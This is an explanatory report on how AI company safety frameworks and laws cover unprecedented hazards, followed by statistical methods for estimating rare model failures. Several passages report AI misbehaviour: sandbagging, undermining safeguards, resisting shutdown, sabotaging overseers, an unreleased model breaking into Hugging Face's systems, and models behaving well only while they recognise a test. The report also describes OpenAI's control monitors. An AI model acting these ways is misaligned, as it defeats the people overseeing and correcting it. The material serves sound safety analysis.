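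Companies revise their frameworks often, and revision is the main way a new hazard gets onto a list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached its fourth version in April. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still using in September 2026 to classify a new model, Astra.

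### OpenAI's five criteria

In 2023, the first version of OpenAI's framework included a workstream for finding new categories of risk as they emerged, which the company called "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version has no such workstream. OpenAI now makes a broad assessment that draws on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments, then applies five criteria. If a capability creates a risk that meets all five, it becomes a Tracked Category, so OpenAI tests for it before major releases and prepares safeguards in advance.

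| Criterion | What OpenAI must be able to show | Effect on unprecedented hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A chain of causes leads from the capability to severe harm | Excludes hazards that nobody has imagined |
| Measurable | Existing or feasible tests closely track the potential for that harm | Excludes hazards that nobody knows how to test for |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars | Neutral |
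| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using the tools of about 2021 | Favours them |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People would feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy would exist | Excludes gradual harms that people could still repair |

The "net new" criterion is unusual in risk management because it directs attention away from the accident record. An ordinary ransomware attack would not meet it, since criminals were already carrying out such attacks in 2021. An attack that one person could launch on thousands of well-defended companies at once might meet it. OpenAI applies the same idea to its two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it could open a new kind of route to severe harm, one that has "no ready precedent". OpenAI adds in a footnote that harms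 which have never occurred may still need significant safeguards.

The "measurable" criterion makes it harder to cover hazards without precedent, because they are the least likely to have good tests. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework split an older category, model autonomy, into three. OpenAI kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category but moved the other two off the main list, partly because their threat models were not mature enough. These were a model's ability to carry out long tasks without direction and its ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI also took nuclear and radiological capabilities off the main list, citing the physical obstacles to building a nuclear weapon, such as obtaining fissile material, and the fact that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The second reason limits what OpenAI can measure but doesn't affect how dangerous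 the capability is.

These capabilities became Research Categories, as did undermining safeguards and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. For each category, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on better measurements and share summaries of its findings where feasible. An internal Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes. Some Research Categories also affect how OpenAI handles tracked risks. For example, if a model reaches High in cybersecurity and can also sabotage its overseers, the case for its safeguards must hold up against sabotage. But OpenAI set no date or test result that would require moving most of these capabilities onto the main list.

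The fifth criterion matters most for slow harms. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI explained that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, that other policies cover political manipulation, and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. It did not say which criterion persuasion fails. A gradual loss of trust in news and elections would probably fail the fifth, because people would not all feel its effects at once. A gradual harm can still qualify if it is irremediable, but OpenAI would have to judge in advance that no remedy will work, which is difficult when people have years to try one.

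Fortune (2025) reported that some specialists praised the updated framework's clearer categories and greater emphasis on autonomous replication and evasion of safeguards, while others had concerns about the changes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. The Research Categories partly address this objection, because OpenAI studies some dangers that it can't yet measure. They don't help with a hazard that is in neither the Research Categories nor the Tracked Categories.

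### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic sets thresholds for four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research in key fields. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks by a model's users, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind both list. If a criminal used a model to shut down hospital networks, that would be an unlisted hazard under Anthropic's framework.

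Anthropic can add other dangers through its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report must cover at least the four listed threats and give the criteria Anthropic used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess. An outside expert who thinks a hazard is missing can use those criteria to argue for including it, but Anthropic does not commit to any procedure for finding unlisted hazards. Between reports, it must publish an extra analysis if a new model goes significantly beyond earlier ones in weapons, misalignment or automated research, but not if the model is dangerous only in some other way.

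Google DeepMind's framework covers four areas: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the combined area of AI research and misalignment. The company added manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, although both had access to much the same evidence. Google DeepMind also says that it continues to assess whether severe risks may arise in other areas and will update its approach "as appropriate". Of the three companies, it comes closest to a standing promise to look for unlisted hazards, but it gives no method, schedule or required output for the search.

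The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which catch significant risks at a lower level of ability than the company's main thresholds. They make the framework more sensitive in some of the areas it already covers but do not add new ones. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement and has limited external accountability. This matters more for unlisted hazards, because outsiders can at least ask for the results of tests they know about when a hazard is listed.

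Google DeepMind promises to look for hazards outside its list, but not to publish the ones it considered and rejected. Anthropic has to publish its selection criteria, but it does not have to look beyond its list. Requiring both the search and the published criteria would be a clear improvement and take little extra work. None of the three companies commits to holding back a model because of a hazard outside its list, although Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its policy does not cover.

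### How the frameworks score on unknown risks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, an AI risk management group. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

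One criterion covers the search for unknown risks, mainly through open-ended red teaming. All twelve companies scored between 0%, which means the framework does not mention the subject, and 10%, which means it barely acknowledges it. Amazon and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". No company described a process for discovering new categories of danger.

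Low scores were common on other criteria too, but companies could often raise those scores by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%. Companies have almost nothing to copy for finding unknown risks. Most also failed to explain why they left out particular known risks, so readers cannot tell whether a company considered a hazard and rejected it or never thought of it.

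The scores measure written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they commit to. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in research published in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues did not count work of that kind because it may have been a single experiment. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports test results, even though it had committed in its framework to sharing them. The assessment also did not judge the quality of the promised processes, so a company could score well for a badly designed search.

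There are other reasons for caution. SaferAI staff helped develop the standard that the criteria come from, and SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. The assessment also covers an older version of Anthropic's policy. The newer version's requirement to publish selection criteria might earn some credit, but it would not count as a process for discovering new risks. The finding on unknown risks is more reliable than the ranking because it depends on a provision being missing from all twelve documents, rather than on fine judgements about quality.

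The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, publishes an AI Safety Index that looks beyond the frameworks, using 33 indicators in six areas, including research output and model cards. It rates Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, at 21% to 20%. They attribute the difference to their narrower focus, since Meta made more explicit written commitments to model its risks. The SaferAI scores are more useful for finding out what a company has promised to do about unlisted hazards, while the Index is a better guide to general safety practice.

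### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act uses the term for risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. One person's use of a frontier model to make a biological weapon could qualify, even if nobody else used the model. The definition is narrower than the term's meaning in discussions of the whole economy, and it might not cover a fault in a modest model that every accountant in Europe relied on.

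Providers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others, in three steps:

1. They compile a list of risks that could stem from the model, across the five areas of harm in the Act. They draw on information about the model and on outside sources, such as research and incident data.
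2. They analyse the characteristics of each risk, including how fast it could develop, whether it could set off further harms and how hard it would be to reverse.
3. They decide which of the listed risks are systemic.

A risk that passes the third step joins the four named ones. The provider must then write scenarios for it, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable. The Code's appendix gives examples well beyond weapons and hacking, including risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. The Code also requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. On paper, the Code imposes a much stronger duty to search for unlisted risks than any of the three company frameworks.

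It is harder to see how companies carry out this duty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the EU Code and Californian law, describes "structured processes" for identifying systemic risks. The four categories these processes produced match the four that the Code names. OpenAI may have looked for other risks and found none that qualified. The document is only a public summary of OpenAI's full framework, so the company may also have considered other risks without publishing them. Outsiders therefore cannot use the document to check whether the second half of the duty is working.

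OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation because the Code names it. A legal requirement to list a hazard does not by itself give a company a way to measure it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", has no graded tiers for it as it does for the other three risks, and argues that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

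### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The threat of fines makes existing promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises few and vague. A company that promised to search for unlisted hazards could be fined for failing to do so.

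The law's definition of catastrophic risk has several parts, and a hazard must satisfy all of them. The risk must be "foreseeable and material". The frontier model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

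- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The word "foreseeable" excludes hazards that nobody has imagined. The EU definition also depends partly on foreseeability, but it covers "actual" effects as well, so an unforeseen harm can qualify once it begins. Under California's law, such a harm would become foreseeable after it had happened once, but it would still have to fit one of the three kinds of conduct. As enacted, the law requires a state department to recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but it doesn't require a similar review of the definition of catastrophic risk.

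A narrow definition lets companies tell what the law covers and lets courts decide whether an incident meets the test. It also means the state does not have to argue about whether AI contributed to a broad social trend. SB 53 sets only a minimum, so companies can include other risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, uses the law's figures and the phrase "single incident" but introduces them with "including", which leaves room for other severe harms.

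### A slow harm under each text

An invented example shows how much these definitions matter. Suppose that five million small firms use AI agents for their bookkeeping. The agents make small mistakes in tax, invoices and stock records, which cost each firm an average of $5,000 a year. The bookkeepers who would once have caught the mistakes have moved to other work. The total loss is

5,000,000 × $5,000 = $25 billion a year,

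or $250 billion over ten years, but no firm ever suffers a loss large enough to make the news.

| Text | Would this loss qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Probably not | The loss is large enough, but it is gradual, firms could repair it by hiring auditors, and no test of a single model would measure it |
| Anthropic's policy | Probably not | Anthropic sets no time limit on a catastrophe, but reserves the term for harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
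| Google DeepMind's framework | Not at present | The loss falls outside the company's four areas, though the company could add a fifth |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly | The loss affects society as a whole, but it must also be specific to the most advanced models |
| SB 53 | No | Each firm's loss is a separate incident, and the agents do none of the listed things |

Only the EU Code provides a clear way to cover bookkeeping errors, and it depends on the provider thinking of them in the first step and judging them systemic in the third. The provider has little incentive to do so, because each risk it adds requires more analysis and possibly more safeguards. If cheaper models a generation behind the frontier make the same errors, the provider can also argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models. It would probably be right under the Act, even though this would not reduce the firms'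 losses.

These frameworks were not meant to handle every harm. Tax authorities, accounting standards and consumer law already deal with bad bookkeeping, and one of them might expose the losses. The gap is more serious for a slow harm that no existing regulator is responsible for, such as a general decline in people's ability to work without AI. It is also serious when many suppliers contribute to a harm, since each can truthfully say that its own share is small.

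### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Developers use a similar argument about sudden catastrophes, based on marginal risk, which is the risk that a new model adds to what already exists. If three companies already offer a model that can write a certain kind of malware, a fourth company may prevent very few attacks by withholding its own. Google DeepMind includes this reasoning in its decisions about misuse, and considers the marginal risk of its own release "likely low" if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public.

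The reasoning can be misleading over a long series of releases even when it is sound for a single one. Suppose the tools available in 2021 created a 0.1% annual chance of a certain catastrophe, and each new model raises the current risk by a tenth, an increase its developer considers too small to matter.

| Release | Increase over the previous model | Annual risk | Increase since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
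| 1st | 10% | 0.11% | 10% |
| 8th | 10% | 0.21% | 114% |
| 16th | 10% | 0.46% | 359% |
| 24th | 10% | 0.98% | 885% |

After 24 releases, the risk is nearly ten times its original level (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8), yet every developer has correctly reported a 10% increase. Because each comparison uses a new baseline, none shows the total increase, which a comparison with 2021 would reveal.

The frameworks use both fixed and moving baselines. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic judges help with novel weapons against the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a company can't conclude that a model adds nothing merely because last year's model could do the same. Companies use the moving baseline later, when they decide what safeguards a dangerous model needs.

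OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but if one company released a model with very weak safeguards, every other company with such a clause could still relax its own to a slightly higher level. An attacker who could not access the weakest model would then find all the others easier to misuse. Stelling and colleagues warn that comparisons with competitors could lead companies to collectively weaken their standards in this way.

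Anthropic has tighter rules on disclosure. Its Risk Reports must estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, even where the company's own contribution is small. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Risk can still accumulate under these rules, but the reports make it visible. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, it could let the least careful ones set the pace.

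Google DeepMind also considers the "historical incidence and severity of related events" when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. A hazard without precedent has a historical incidence of zero, which a decision-maker could easily mistake for a sign that the risk is low. The company leaves incidence out of the equivalent list of considerations for automated AI research, which is sensible because there is little history to count.

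A fixed baseline would not solve the problem for unlisted hazards. Comparing today's risk with that of 2021 requires data that someone chose to collect at the time. Nobody would have recorded the cost of AI bookkeeping errors in the early years unless they already suspected it would grow.

### Dangers that nobody detects

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI, criticises company frameworks for not allowing for dangers that the developer fails to detect. The frameworks' texts give some support to this criticism. Under Google DeepMind's rules, a model that reaches none of the capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action if a model's test scores stay below the warning levels. In both cases, a model with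 a danger that nobody tested for would get the same result as a harmless one.

The criticism is too sweeping for listed hazards. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better ways of drawing out its abilities. It also says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. These are real allowances for error, but developers can only add such margins to tests they have thought of running.

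Developers have good reasons to focus on concrete threats. When a threat is named, they can design a test, set a threshold and decide on a response before the dangerous model exists, and outsiders can check whether they did what they promised. A promise to guard against unknown dangers is much harder to audit. Developers also have limited time and expert staff. OpenAI believes only a few capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, and it uses strict criteria so that the worst risks get enough attention. Companies have other policies for lesser harms.

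Taken too far, this argument turns a lack of knowledge into a reason for inaction. Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI from its framework because it considers the research on them immature. Much of that research is immature, but research on almost any hazard without precedent would be too.

OpenAI's Astra model is the best test so far of a concrete threshold. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes it as the first model the company has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI had defined that level in advance and had said it would halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the level, the company applied its strictest security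 rules to work with the model and kept many tasks paused until they met those rules. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

But the preparation was incomplete. In 2025 OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, yet it was still rewriting it when Astra arrived. Another unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. Listing cyberattacks as a hazard had not ensured that OpenAI monitored every way one might begin.

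OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Some of its new controls depend less on naming a hazard in advance. Stronger isolation limits what a model can reach, whatever it is doing. Automated monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicious action. They use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. These controls could help in emergencies that nobody has described, but they work best against harms that begin with a forbidden action. They would miss the bookkeeping errors, because every faulty entry would come from an authorised agent doing its assigned job.

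## Estimating the likelihood of events that have never happened

OpenAI's new monitors use a lot of computing power. To decide whether such a precaution is worthwhile, a developer needs some idea of how likely the harm is, even if it has never happened. Several methods estimate this likelihood from test results, lesser incidents or invented scenarios, but each depends on an assumption that often fails for AI.

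### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a company puts its paper-buying agent through 10,000 test orders and none of them goes wrong. If the agent fails on each order with probability p, and the orders are independent, the chance of a clean result in n orders is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

so a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who set it out in 1983.

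If 10,000 test orders produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. At that rate, a billion customer orders would produce 300,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the company could not learn that from these tests.

Testers can also use the rule to decide how many runs they need. A claim that an agent causes damage in less than 1% of runs needs about 300 clean runs, so *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act on networks, plans a few hundred for each condition. Accepting lower confidence reduces the number needed. By the exact formula in *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 clean runs are enough to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%. But showing that a rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many runs, so a claim of less than one in a million would take three million.

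A reported rate of zero needs an upper limit. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) states that "zero is not a rate" and cites a study of scheming that found no misgrading by an OpenAI model in 2,800 runs. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 2,800, or about 0.11%. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra also includes a share of 0.0%, and a reader would need the number of samples to calculate its upper limit.

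Whether a clean result should change anyone's mind depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur compares a model that has a worrying harm rate p with one that has half that rate. A clean result in n tests multiplies the odds of the worrying rate by

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The table applies this to 520 clean tests, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, for an assessor who initially considers the two rates equally likely.

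| Worrying rate | Half that rate | Chance of the worrying rate after 520 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 49.9% |

A benchmark result with no failures is strong evidence against common harms but almost none against very rare ones. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 tests without a failure could not halve the odds that a harm exists if it would occur at a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000.

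Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence about a model's safety than a fixed list of questions can. In an illustration by Kaur, a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. Passive tests for a one-in-1,000 harm would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence. But if a team breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure provides no evidence, however high its success rate. Assessors therefore need to know how the team performs against models already known to be safe, which developers seldom have.

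All these calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cautions that statistical certificates for AI agents rest on assumptions that audits do not check. The most troubling failure occurs when a model recognises a test and behaves well only while it lasts. A million more tests of the same kind would then add almost no evidence, because their results would all depend on the same decision by the model.

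Asking a model each question only once can miss harmful answers that appear when the question is repeated. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely response, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The expected number of failures also depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of queries under three definitions of failure. The strictest covers only harmful answers, and the broadest also includes gibberish.

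### The chance that the next incident is of a new kind

The rule of three works for a failure that the tester can name in advance. I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked together on German codes during the Second World War, found a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a type nobody has recorded. Good published it in 1953. If a database holds N incidents, and f₁ types of incident have occurred exactly once, then

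P(next incident is of a new type) ≈ f₁ ÷ N.

If a database holds 1,000 incidents and 60 types have occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next incident will be a new type is 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6%. The estimate treats an incident picked at random from the database as if it had just arrived. That incident would be a new type if no other incident shared its type, which is true of 60 of the 1,000. At that rate, the next 50 incidents would include about three new types.

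The estimate assumes that the next incident comes from the same mix as the last 1,000. In AI, the mix changes whenever developers release a new kind of product. Suppose AI agents do not appear in the old records but cause 20% of next year's incidents, and that half of the agents' incidents are of new types. The chance is then

0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 50% = 14.8%,

more than twice the original estimate.

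The estimate also depends on how finely the database sorts its incidents. If its managers used only the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, each subdomain would probably soon contain at least two incidents. No type would then have been seen exactly once, so the estimate would be zero even though the incidents were just as unusual. Uneven reporting is a further problem because unusual incidents that nobody reports are not counted.

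Most new types of incident will be minor. If 1,000 incidents happen each year and a certain catastrophe happens once in 200 years, the catastrophe contributes 1 in 200,000 to the chance that the next incident is new. The formula is therefore of little use for estimating the risk of a catastrophe, but it is more useful for measuring how quickly a list of hazards is going out of date. A regulator could calculate this chance every year using the same categories, and a rise would be a good reason to spend more on open-ended searches.

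### Extrapolating from small tests to wide use

Testers can learn more from each request by measuring how often it produces a harmful reply. A request that a model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 still has a 0.01% chance of getting one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the request's elicitation probability. The worst request among a million will usually have a much higher elicitation probability than the worst among 1,000, because there are more requests to choose from. The paper's method forecasts how much higher, using the statistics of extreme values such as record floods.

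1. The tester estimates the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test.
2. The tester converts each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. The tester takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. The tester extends the line to the number of queries expected after release.

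If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, a straight line means that

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ,

where the tester gets the constants C and k from the line. In the invented example below, the exponent halves with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The developer has tested 1,000 queries and forecasts the last two rows.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
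|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻², or 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹, or 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who saw only refusals in the test would have learned from the forecast that some user would probably find a request that the model complies with one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from as few as 100 of them, and checked the forecasts against sets of up to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of settings, forecasts of the worst query had an average error of 1.7 orders of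 magnitude, or a factor of about 50. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. An estimate that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The researchers also gave a model up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions on topics such as whether to avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with real tools.

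Many individually tiny probabilities can also add up. If users send a million queries, and each has a one in a million chance of producing a certain harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Most of the chemical and biological experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because repeated sampling is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce that expense with a technique called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect its harmful answers, and then give each answer a weight equal to its probability in the normal model divided by its probability in the altered one. Suppose that an answer appears once in 10,000 samples from the normal model and once in ten from the altered model. In 500 samples from the altered model, the tester would expect 50 harmful answers, each with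 a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is

50 × 0.001 ÷ 500 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. Direct sampling would probably have produced no harmful answers at all in 500 attempts. In their tests, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate rare failure rates by comparing a model before and after safety training, reversing the change until the failure becomes common, and then extrapolating back to the trained model. In one test, a model had to write code that compares two secret passwords without its running time revealing anything about them. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures, and measuring the rate directly took a few hundred thousand. An early version of the method used 4,096 attempts and came within a factor of about 2.5 of the directly measured rate. Across 41 tests of the finished method,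 37 estimates fell within a factor of three of the measured rate, with failure rates as low as about one in 100,000.

Other researchers leave the model unaltered. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift their sampling towards half-finished answers that look likely to end badly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. Nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten, would give one in a billion, a rate too low to measure directly. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt methods that physicists and chemists use for rare events.

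With these methods, a developer who has access to a model's internals can now measure failure rates that were out of reach a few years ago. It is still difficult to get from failure rates on test questions to failure rates on real ones. Jones and colleagues assume that both kinds of question come from the same source, but acknowledge that attackers adapt their requests and that users find new purposes for a model. Angell and colleagues tested how much small changes in wording matter by having another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

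The estimates also cover only the model's answers, not any harm that results. A recipe for a poison injures nobody unless someone obtains the materials and uses them, so an assessor must still estimate the rest of the risk pathway. Assessors also cannot use this method for hazards that nobody has imagined, because someone must define a bad behaviour before anyone can measure its rate.

### Correcting for a flawed argument

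A very low estimate of risk may be wrong because the reasoning behind it contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report that puts a risk at one in a million gives the probability only on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

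Suppose a developer's safety report puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. There is a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is flawed the risk is 1%. The full probability is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the possibility of a mistake. The next table keeps the report's estimate at one in a million and varies the other two numbers.

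| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 0.01% | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 in a million | 11 in a million | 101 in a million |
| 1% | 2 in a million | 101 in a million | 1,001 in a million |
| 10% | 11 in a million | 1,001 in a million | 10,001 in a million |

In most of the table, the report's own figure of one in a million hardly affects the answer, so the developer would do better to look for mistakes than to calculate that figure more precisely.

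#### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues collect evidence that a 0.1% chance of error is, if anything, optimistic. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the leading journals do. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of the drugs they give, even though a wrong dose can be fatal. Experts also make mistakes in modeling. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15 because their model left out reactions in one form of lithium, even though they understood the underlying physics.

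The main example is a particle accelerator in New York. Before it opened, physicists considered whether its collisions might create an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis calculated. The argument did contain an error, because it treated the survival of the Earth and Moon as evidence of safety even though nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. The accelerator had run for five years before two researchers noticed. Their corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion per year, so the mistake turned out to be harmless, but the physicists who approved the accelerator could not have known that.

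Later claims went much further. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing black holes at the Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to show that the actual risk is that low.

#### Objections to the correction

Extra uncertainty could lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but it is more likely to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that the method could forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause one. This reply applies less well to advanced AI, because people have described plausible ways it could cause severe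 harm.

Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. They suppose a 90% chance that their method is wrong and that readers should take a reported risk of one in a billion at face value. If their method would have raised that risk to one in a million, the combined estimate is still about one in 10 million, 100 times the reported figure.

The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a 0.1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. In the earlier example, the risk returns to almost exactly one in a million. The safety study for the Large Hadron Collider took this approach, using three arguments. Several theories predict that any small black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones in the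 Earth and other bodies. If both arguments failed, the survival of old, dense stars showed that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

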